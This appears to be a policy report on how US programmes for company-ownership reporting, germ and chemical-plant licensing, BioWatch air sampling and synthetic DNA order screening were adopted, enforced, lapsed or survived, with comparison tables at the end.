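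The Treasury left the law unenforced for 24 days, then relied on an exemption. The Act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. The secretary used that power to exempt over 99.9 percent of the companies that had been covered.

On 16 December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama decision, holding that Congress could require the reports under its power over interstate commerce and that they were not an unreasonable search (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). The challengers appealed although their members no longer had to file. The National Small Business Association wanted the justices to strike the Act down so that no future administration could revive it (Law360, *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional,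 Justices Told*). The government answered that its exemption might make the case moot. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear that case and a similar one (MLex, 2026, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*).

By then the exemption was permanent. In U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), released on 11 August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons had already reported. A small-business lobby had asked for this, according to American Banker's *Business group asks Treasury to destroy CTA data*. The deletion may matter more than the exemption, because a later administration could reverse the exemption with a new rule but would have to collect millions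 of reports again.

On 27 October the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon. They argue that FinCEN rewrote the Act, skipped required steps and did not properly consult the U.S. attorney general and the homeland security secretary, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). They have asked the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to complete by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that nobody outside the agency knows whether the deletion has begun. The exemptions stay in force while the case proceeds.

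States have not filled the gap. New York's ownership law has taken effect, but with a smaller scope than its sponsors first planned, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Under a 2016 FinCEN rule, banks must still ask a company who owns it when it opens an account. Investigators can therefore get some of the same information one bank at a time, though Bisanz and colleagues point out that FinCEN is legally required to revise that rule too.

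## Licensing laboratories and chemical plants, and sampling city air

Three American programs against biological and chemical attack involve far fewer people than the bank and company-ownership rules, which affected tens of millions of ordinary people. The select agent program licenses laboratories that hold dangerous germs and toxins. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required chemical plants to guard their stocks. BioWatch tests the air of large cities for germs. Auditors have criticized BioWatch most harshly, yet it is still funded in 2026. CFATS had the support of the industry it regulated, but Congress let it lapse.

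### How the germ licence came about

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, now known as select agents, and to regulate their transfer. From 1997 a laboratory had to register before it sent or received a select agent, but one that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to tell anyone.

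In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, one of them Patrick Leahy, who had opposed Clipper. Five people died, six recovered after inhaling spores and eleven caught the milder skin form (Mauroni 2026, *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*). Investigators had no national list of the laboratories that held anthrax.

The PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for certain people, such as convicted felons, to possess a select agent. In June 2002, Congress extended registration to everyone who possessed or used select agents and required checks on their staff. The 2002 act passed the House by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0.

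The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) license work on biological agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) licenses work on those that threaten livestock and crops. A laboratory applying for a license lists the agents it wants, where it will keep them and who will have access. Each of those people sends an FBI form and two fingerprint cards to the bureau's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. The group checks for legal bars to access, including a serious criminal record, illegal drug use, or citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. An approval lasts three years. Federal law also requires laboratories to have safeguards that keep the agents from terrorists and other criminals, and inspectors visit to check that those safeguards are in place.

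In 2024 CDC and APHIS made 196 inspections, 53 of them jointly, and the program denied access to 18 people, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025). Registered organisations fell from 291 in 2015 to about 230 in the early 2020s. The denials are few compared with the several thousand people who have access, but people who know they would fail probably don't apply.

### Complaints, accidents and reforms

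Scientists objected to the new rules from the start. Laboratories had to register, write security plans and put their staff through the FBI check within months, and the government was not ready either. According to a Federal Register notice copied on vLex, the agencies began granting provisional access in November 2003 because the attorney general had not finished the first risk assessments. Some institutions gave up their collections. Iowa State University had destroyed its anthrax strains in October 2001, before the 2002 act, to avoid guarding them.

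The best test of the claim that the rules drove out research comes from Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2010 paper, they counted publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Papers and authors both increased, which is unsurprising because federal funding for biodefence had grown enormously. But each million dollars produced between a half and a fifth as many papers as before, and researchers left the field faster than in a comparison field. Some of the extra money went on buildings and on work that takes years to publish, so the rules probably do not explain the whole drop in papers per dollar. There is good evidence that the rules made research more expensive, but not that research collapsed.

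President Obama accepted much of the complaint. In his executive order of July 2010, reproduced by CustomsMobile, he warned that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". He told the agencies to designate the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse as "Tier 1" and to consider shortening the rest of the list. The 2012 rules dropped some agents and tightened security for Tier 1, which includes anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. Employers now had to judge whether people were suitable before giving them access to Tier 1 agents, and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

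The suitability rule responded to the anthrax case. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked lawfully with anthrax at an Army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the sender kept his access for several years after the new checks began, because a search for criminal records does not identify a trusted employee who has none.

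The program has also missed accidents. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had spent more than a decade sending nearly 200 laboratories live anthrax that it believed it had killed. Dugway was registered and had passed inspections. The government responded with stricter rules for proving that a sample is dead. In January 2024 it proposed revising those rules again and adding new duties for high-containment laboratories (notice reproduced by Justia, 2024).

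The law requires a review of the list every two years, so scientists have a regular occasion to argue for removing an agent. APHIS's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024) announced the latest revision, which dropped *Brucella abortus*, a cattle disease whose listing had hampered vaccine research. The law itself has no expiry date. (Licences cover materials that somebody already holds, which is why officials also want checks on orders for synthetic DNA.)

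### Chemical plants

Congress created CFATS in October 2006 through a clause in a spending law that authorized the program for three years. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes how it worked. A plant that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals had to report to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Officials identified the plants where an attack could do the most harm, about 3,200 of 45,000 in 2023. Each of these plants wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards, covering areas such as fences, access and computer security, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The plants chose how to meet the standards, much as telephone companies could under the 1994 wiretap law.

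Plants also had to check whether employees and unescorted visitors had terrorist ties. Companies cannot see the government's watchlist, so from December 2015 the department checked names against it for them, first at the riskiest plants and from 2019 at all of them. When the program ended, it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people. Over its lifetime it found 13 who were on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 a match. Few security programs allow even this rough an estimate of the cost of a result. Being on the watchlist does not show that someone was planning anything, and the department has not said what became of the 13.

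The early years were much worse. According to an internal memo leaked in December 2011, the department had not approved a single security plan more than four years after the program began. In 2013 GAO estimated that reviewing the plans would take another seven to nine years. Congress kept renewing the program throughout this period, mostly through annual spending laws that it had to pass anyway. A separate law in 2014 gave the program four more years, the department worked through the backlog, and shorter extensions followed. In July 2020 the Senate passed a bill to extend the program for another three years (Security Magazine, *US Senate passes bill to extend CFATS*, 2020).

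That extension ran out at the end of July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for two more years. The Senate usually passes uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which takes minutes but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked quick passage, according to Axios (2023). He wanted Congress to look harder at whether federal programs duplicate one another. Senate leaders could still have held an ordinary vote, which can take days. HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* recounts that senators instead worked late to finish the annual defence bill, then left town until September. Paul could only delay the bill, and it died because Senate leaders did not think it was worth the time.

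The legal power behind CFATS expired, as it later did for Section 702 surveillance, but CFATS had no transition rule to extend it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the program, could no longer require plants to report their chemicals or admit inspectors. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that about 100 inspectors switched to a voluntary program, citing their union.

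The industry wanted the program back. It had already paid for fences and cameras, and a national standard meant that careless competitors had to pay too. Trade groups including the American Chemistry Council backed an amendment to the defence bill by Representative Laurel Lee of Florida, according to 3E, a chemical-compliance firm. In June 2024 Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee to set aside $70 million to run CFATS. Neither amendment revived the program. In January 2025 Paul, the senator who had objected, became chairman of the Senate committee that would handle a renewal, so he now has much more say over whether one gets a hearing.

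CFATS lost money and staff after its authority lapsed. The administration's 2026 budget request eliminated funding for the program, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*. GAO found that CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and that the agency had stopped most of the on-site assessments in its voluntary program. CISA has not studied how the lapse affected security. Its old inspection data are in such poor order that GAO could not use them, so it may no longer be possible to test independently how well the inspections worked.

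The six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed all called the loss of watchlist vetting their biggest security problem. Their answers cannot be generalized to all 3,200 plants, because GAO chose companies that had experience with the program and were willing to talk. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting to plants that want it, but DHS refused in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns. A voluntary program would raise a harder privacy question than the old one did, because employers would be sending their workers' names to the government without a law requiring it.

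### City air

President Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, fifteen months after the anthrax letters. The idea was to detect a cloud of germs before anyone fell ill, since antibiotics against anthrax work far better before symptoms start. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) describes more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas. A sample becomes an alarm in these steps:

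1. The sampler draws air through a filter.
2. A local worker collects the filter every day of the year and takes it to a laboratory.
3. The laboratory looks for stretches of DNA that belong to a handful of germs, such as those that cause anthrax, plague and tularemia.
4. If it finds one, it tests for other stretches from the same germ. A second positive makes a "BioWatch Actionable Result".
5. Local and federal officials confer, take more samples, ask hospitals about unusual illness and decide whether there has been an attack.

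A result arrives 12 to 36 hours after a release, depending on when a worker next changes the filter. The system can help only if the attacker releases enough of a germ on the test list upwind of a sampler in a covered city.

GAO reported in 2015 that BioWatch had produced 149 of these results from 2003 to 2014, none of them from an attack. DHS dislikes the term "false alarm" because the laboratories often found real DNA from bacteria that live naturally in soil and animals, or from their harmless relatives. That distinction does little to help a mayor decide whether to hand out antibiotics. Local officials never ordered an evacuation or mass treatment because of a result. This suggests that they had learned to wait for other evidence, which uses up the hours that the system is supposed to save.

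The laboratory test gave few false alarms for the number of filters it checked. If there were about 600 samplers throughout, the 149 alarms came from some 2.6 million filters, or about one in 18,000. But there were no attacks to detect, so every alarm was false. The rarity of real attacks was also an argument against Total Information Awareness.

DHS planned to replace the filters with machines that would test the air on the spot and report within hours. GAO found in 2012 that the department had approved this upgrade, known as Generation 3, without properly comparing the alternatives. GAO put its lifetime cost at $5.8 billion. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson cancelled the upgrade in April 2014. A DHS official told senators that the department had put the next replacement, Biodefense for the 21st Century, on hold pending an assessment, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch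 Replacement Program on Hold*.

In 2015 GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable information about what the existing BioWatch samplers could detect, because it had never set performance requirements for detecting an attack of a given size. In 2021 the department's inspector general found that BioWatch did not test for several germs that DHS considered threats, and that some samplers were unsecured.

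BioWatch has nevertheless survived the breakup of its parent, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, under the 2026 homeland security spending law. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expects the office's work to lose influence now that a coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary. BioWatch moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists $84 million in transfers for a "Biological Support Program" that probably includes BioWatch, though the analysis does not name it. In July FEMA offered $35 million in grants for up to 40 local partners, under agreements that could run until 2031.

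### Did results matter?

None of the three programs can show that it prevented an attack. They can count inspections, filters or names, and CFATS had the most useful count. The history of CFATS also suggests that performance does not decide survival, because Congress renewed the program while it was approving no plans and let it lapse after it had begun to work.

The legal default, meaning what happens if Congress does nothing, better explains which programs survived. CFATS would expire unless both chambers renewed it by a set date, and it lapsed in 2023, when its renewal was not attached to a bill Congress had to pass. BioWatch is funded through a spending law that Congress must pass in some form, so a member who wanted to end the program would have to fight to remove its funding. The select agent law stays in force until Congress repeals it. It regulates a small group of people, many of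 whom depend on federal grants, and changing the list of regulated agents could resolve their main complaints.

Each program's supporters mattered less than one would expect. The chemical industry is far larger and richer than the local health departments and laboratories that receive BioWatch money, but it needed a Senate vote and they did not. BioWatch also collects germs rather than information about people, so privacy groups never had much reason to campaign against it.

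BioWatch's results counted against it when DHS had to make a new decision. The $5.8 billion upgrade needed approval to go ahead, and critical audits helped get it cancelled. The basic system needed only the same funding each year. Officials may also have kept it for fear of being blamed if they removed the samplers and an attack followed, though no document shows that this decided the matter.

The public argument in late 2026 is about doing more biodefence monitoring. A New York Times article in November complained that the government had not modernised or expanded BioWatch enough (Mauroni, 2026, *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*). Mauroni thought the article's headline was clickbait. In September, officials in DHS's science directorate said new technology was forcing them to rethink how the department detects biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance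 capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

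## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The select agent program licenses laboratories that hold dangerous germs, but a biologist can also order genes from a company. She enters a sequence of DNA letters, called bases or nucleotides, on the company's website, and the company makes the molecule and mails it to her. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook used poliovirus's published sequence and commercially available DNA to make infectious virus without starting from a live sample.

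For about twenty years, companies that make DNA voluntarily checked who was ordering and what they ordered. In April 2024 the US government announced that researchers could spend federal life-science money only with suppliers that screen, and on 5 November 2026 it added testing and penalties. Screening lets companies, and sometimes the FBI, see private research, much as the bank and airline checks let officials see private finances and travel, but it has met far less resistance than either.

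### One order

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe the procedure that an industry group adopted in 2009 and the similar one that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended in 2010. Combined, they work roughly like this for a university biologist who orders a gene:

1. She gives her name, institution, shipping address, telephone number and e-mail. The supplier confirms her identity, checks government lists of barred customers and looks for warning signs about the buyer, the destination or the intended use.
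2. Software compares her sequence with a database of regulated germs and toxins and with GenBank, a public collection of known DNA sequences. Cells read DNA three bases at a time, so the software also translates the order into protein from three starting points on each of the molecule's two strands, and compares the six results with known proteins.
3. If the closest match is a regulated germ or toxin, a human expert reviews the order and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more checks on the customer.
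4. For those checks, the supplier asks what she wants the sequence for and verifies her independently. A customer with no institution or publications can offer references.
5. The supplier fills the order or refuses it. If it still has doubts, it contacts the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction.
6. The supplier keeps its records for eight years. That is the time limit for prosecuting somebody who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

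Human review is the expensive step. Early software raised many false alarms for experts to check while the price of DNA was falling, so the cost of review took a growing share of the revenue from each order.

If screening flags nothing, only the supplier and any outside firm that does its screening see the order. Customers have worried mainly about commercial secrecy, since an order can reveal a drug or enzyme that a company has not yet patented. Blackwatch, an early screening program, protected that secrecy by checking orders against its own list of dangerous genomes, so suppliers did not have to send orders to an outside database. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, encrypts both the order and its list of dangerous sequences and compares them in encrypted form, so neither leaks.

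Customers have had few other reasons to object. Most are drug companies, universities and contract research firms (Mehta and Hopkins 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). They are used to safety committees, grant conditions and export rules. The check also concerns a molecule, whereas the 1998 bank proposal would have examined where a person's money came from.

Almost everybody who wrote to the FDIC about the bank proposal opposed it. By contrast, when HHS published draft guidance on DNA orders in November 2009, scientists and policy specialists who met at Washington's main science association thought it too weak. They questioned its 200-base minimum length and its focus on select agents. In a second consultation in 2020, commenters broadly agreed screening should cover stretches as short as 40 to 50 bases, though some worried about the burden on researchers. The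 people who answer such notices are specialists, so the comments are weak evidence of what the wider public would think.

A customer whose order is refused has no right of appeal. In 2010, HHS rejected a suggestion to create one because companies already refuse orders for many reasons. Congress, by contrast, made an appeals process a condition of the airline passenger scheme.

### Why companies started screening

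Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen its orders. Two later events pushed others to follow. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious felony. In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian bought a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA using an invented company name and the address of a London house.

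That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium. They wanted to prevent misuse and have clear regulation in place before anything went wrong, and they hoped to avoid more laws like the smallpox law. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The group depended on volunteers and eventually stopped operating.

In 2009, a German industry group was finishing a code that required human experts to review matches. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, undercut it by proposing an automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that many companies already did better, and GeneArt and DNA2.0 withdrew the plan by September.

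Those two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium on 19 November 2009. Its protocol required members to screen every order and have a person review possible matches. HHS published its draft guidance eight days later and the final version in October 2010. According to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the HHS guidance was the first on screening from any national government.

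The guidance was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because it was easier to update than a law and required no new regulator. But a federal advisory board had already recommended in December 2006 that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers were complying voluntarily, and that a funding condition would be a strong incentive for suppliers to comply because federal grantees and contractors bought so much of the DNA.

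HHS began reviewing the guidance in 2018, let the work lapse and resumed it in 2020. The resulting *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) remained voluntary but extended the advice from suppliers of double-stranded DNA to suppliers of other kinds of synthetic DNA and RNA, and to the people who use them.

### A rule about where to shop

The government then turned to its own purchasing power. President Biden's October 2023 order on artificial intelligence told the White House science office to write a framework for screening, because officials feared that AI could help people design dangerous sequences. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released on 29 April, required researchers to spend federal life-science money only with suppliers that stated that they screened orders. The same rule applied to buying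 benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. The framework placed no direct requirements on the suppliers or the machines' makers.

Funding agencies wrote the condition into their own rules. The Department of Energy's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Framework* (2024), for example, applied it to the department's grants. California had passed a similar law in 2022 covering purchases by its public universities. The universities then kept a list of suppliers that met the consortium's criteria, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

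*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of the federal condition. From 26 April 2025, suppliers had to screen for sequences of 200 bases or more. From 13 October 2026, they would have had to screen for sequences as short as 50 bases and for a wider range of harmful sequences.

President Trump withdrew Biden's AI order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed an order on biological research that told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He still supported screening, and asked for stronger enforcement and for ways to cover researchers without federal money.

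The replacement framework was due in 90 days but took 18 months. ASPR, the HHS office responsible for preparedness, posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the page would be updated when the new framework was ready. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues still called the path forward uncertain, and the October date for the second stage passed before the replacement appeared. The large suppliers had been screening for more than fifteen years without a legal duty, so the delay probably changed their practice little. It mattered more for small suppliers, whose screening had been inconsistent.

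### The policy of November 2026

The 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening keeps the purchasing condition and adds testing and penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that has campaigned for screening, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

- **Who is bound.** Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
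- **What suppliers do.** They must screen every order of 50 bases or more with a verified screening system, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- **Benchtop machines.** A machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST, the standards agency, has checked.
- **NIST's role.** The agency writes the standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and tests both screening systems and suppliers by posing as an attacker.
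- **Penalties.** A violation can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years without any more. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because compliance bears on federal payments, violators may also face the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.
- **Timetable.** The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full force in October 2027. Officials must review it at least every four years.

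| Stage | Who is bound | Shortest stretch screened | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal guidance, 2010 | Nobody | 200 bases | None |
| Framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal life-science money | 200 bases, then 50 | Funding condition; suppliers vouch for themselves |
| National policy, 2026 | The same buyers | 50 bases | Funding condition; NIST tests suppliers |

Of the policy's changes, the reporting rule most expands what the government can see. Under the 2010 guidance, a supplier tried to resolve its doubts about an order itself and called the FBI if it could not. Now the verified screening systems will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so officials may see orders that turn out to be harmless. Even so, early criticism of the policy focused on gaps and workload rather than privacy.

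The timetable depends on NIST, because suppliers cannot use a verified system until the agency has verified one. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", so Congress could stall the policy without voting against it by giving the agency too little money.

### Who wanted a mandate

Unusually, some DNA suppliers want screening to be mandatory. They already pay to screen orders, and a mandate would impose that cost on competitors that don't. Banks, by contrast, fought the 1998 rule partly because it would have left out their competitors. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed bills to require screening, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that major suppliers want a law covering the whole US market.

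Both parties could support screening as a matter of national security. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Their count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, so it is a better measure of attention than of results. Still, a Democratic president wrote the 2024 condition, and a Republican president replaced it with a stricter version.

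Purchasing power let both presidents act without Congress. It gives the government strong influence because so many American biologists depend on federal money, and foreign suppliers must also comply if they want those customers. The United States accounts for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, including those from foreign suppliers that screen in order to sell there. That estimate is for rules covering the whole US market, but the November policy covers only the federally funded part.

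A law would reach further and would be harder for a later president to undo. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders, backed by audits and simulated attacks. Another bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, is in the House. A narrower House bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to develop technical standards.

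GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published on 3 June, calls for mandatory screening. Its signatories include life-science researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials.

Congress has not made screening mandatory. The current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already seeking a law from the next Congress. It wants the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year of a law's passage, with NIST testing the screening systems. State legislators in California and New York have also introduced bills.

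### Objections to the new policy

Critics most often complain that the policy covers too little. An estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, so the laboratories doing it can still buy from any supplier. The policy includes the hope that its implementation "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but nothing enforces this. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

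*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the reactions of three American experts, all of whom saw some value in the policy.

- Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it as a start but found some key terms vague, and objected that the policy does not require screening of anything shorter than 50 bases. He also expected a great deal of extra work for the biosafety officers at research institutions.
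- Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule applies to new benchtop machines and leaves the many already in laboratories alone. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but does not require it. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.
- Drew Endy of Stanford regarded the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. He worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funds.

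Gronvall had praised the 2010 guidance for its low cost and argued at the time against stricter oversight. Other sceptics then doubted that cheap DNA had made attacks much easier, since building a working germ takes practical skill that people can't get from online information. That argument lowers the expected benefit of screening, though it doesn't make screening useless.

Estimates of costs and benefits are scarce. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a similar ratio in the United States. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for mandatory screening. The ratio must also depend on a guess about how often screening would prevent a disaster, which can't be checked because there has been no attack with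 synthetic DNA. The costs are more certain. SecureDNA and a system from an international biosecurity organisation are free, so small suppliers need not build their own software, although they would still have to pay people to review matches.

Large suppliers could still gain from a mandate, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins treat this as a real risk and suggest addressing it with public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services.

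Mandatory screening also has to work, and tests have found gaps in existing systems. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, warns that AI design tools may make comparing orders with lists of known threats less reliable. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets goals for the field that include having 90 percent of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. Campaigners do not want to reveal which suppliers are weakest, and another of the 2030 goals is to keep bad actors uncertain about which ones might let an order through. Some secrecy is sensible, but it means outsiders will have to rely on NIST's word about whether the checks work.

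### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. Much like the American guidance of 2023, it covers both suppliers and customers. Following the British guidance is not a condition of funding.

The European Commission went straight to a general mandate in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. If it does, private laboratories in Europe will face a stricter rule than those in the United States.

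New Zealand's government put a screening mandate into its Gene Technology Bill, which would also loosen the country's rules on genetically modified organisms. The bill has stalled because of a dispute over those organisms, not because of screening.

Most other countries have no rule. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. They say this is often because governments have not yet considered the subject, rather than because of active opposition. China has no national rule either, but BGI and Tsingke, two of its major suppliers, have joined the American-led consortium and say they screen orders.

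## Which factors separated the programs that survived from those that did not

The chemical plant rules lapsed despite having a statute and a supportive industry, while DNA suppliers screened orders for about fifteen years though no law required it. An explanation that fits one program often fails on the next. Answering the same seven questions for every program, by fixed rules, makes it easier to see where an explanation fails.

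### Thirteen programs and seven questions

The bank and airline schemes each take two rows, because the first version failed and the second succeeded. The coding rules are:

- Watched: "public" if the program covers ordinary people or millions of small firms, "narrow" if it covers one trade or profession, "nobody" if it collects nothing about people who have not volunteered.
- Compelled: "yes" if those whose help the program needed could not lawfully refuse.
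- Payer: whoever bore most of the cost, or "both" if the government and private parties each bore a large part.
- Basis: "statute" if Congress ordered this program, "dated" if that law had an expiry date, "funding" if Congress only pays for it each year, "agency" if officials relied on general powers.
- Told by: "sponsor" if the program's backers gave the account that first reached a national audience, otherwise "critics".
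- Results: "yes" if public evidence shows the program doing its job, "mixed" if the evidence points both ways, "no" if auditors found that it fell short, "none" if there was nothing to go on.
- Crisis: "yes" if the program began within four years of an attack that its sponsors cited.

A question mark means that another reader could reasonably choose differently.

| Program | Watched | Compelled | Payer | Basis | Told by | Results | Crisis |
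|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | public | no | both | agency | sponsor | none | no |
| 1994 wiretap law | public | yes | both | statute | sponsor? | yes | no |
| Total Information Awareness | public | no? | government | agency | critics? | none | yes |
| Policy Analysis Market | nobody | no | government | agency | critics | none? | no? |
| 1998 bank rule | public | yes | firms | agency | critics? | none | no |
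| 2001 bank identity checks | public | yes | firms | statute | sponsor | mixed | yes |
| CAPPS II | public | no? | government | agency? | sponsor? | no | yes |
| Secure Flight | public | yes | both? | statute | sponsor | mixed? | yes |
| Company-ownership reports | public | yes | firms | statute | sponsor | none | no |
| Germ and toxin licences | narrow | yes | both? | statute | sponsor | mixed | yes |
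| Chemical plant rules | narrow | yes | firms | dated | sponsor | mixed | no? |
| BioWatch | nobody | no | government | funding | sponsor | no | yes |
| DNA order screening | narrow | no | firms | none, then purchase condition? | sponsor | mixed | no |

### Four outcomes

A single "survived" column would hide a good deal, so the next table keeps the outcomes apart.

| Program | Legal authority | Money | Use | Revival or later change |
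|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | until 2015 | not known | over by 1996 | later escrow plans failed |
| 1994 wiretap law | yes | yes | yes | wider since 2005 |
| Total Information Awareness | barred in 2003, with a classified exception | ended 2003 | trials only | parts continued in secret |
| Policy Analysis Market | ended 2003 | ended 2003 | never opened | private betting sites |
| 1998 bank rule | none | banks' own | most national banks already did much of it | 2001 law |
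| 2001 bank identity checks | yes | firms' own | yes | wider since 2018 |
| CAPPS II | testing only | for testing | never began | Secure Flight |
| Secure Flight | yes | yes | yes | wider since 2010 |
| Company-ownership reports | law stands | not known | down by over 99.9% | states are suing |
| Germ and toxin licences | yes | yes | yes | list changes every few years |
| Chemical plant rules | lapsed 2023 | mostly gone | voluntary remnant | attempts failed |
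| BioWatch | yes | yes | yes | upgrade cancelled 2014 |
| DNA order screening | voluntary, now a purchase condition | firms' own | yes | stricter from 2026 |

Only five programs have kept their authority and funding and stayed in use. Clipper's legal standard remained in effect for about 19 years after Clipper fell out of use, and the ownership law is still in effect although almost nobody has to file. DNA suppliers, by contrast, were screening orders long before the government had the authority to require it.

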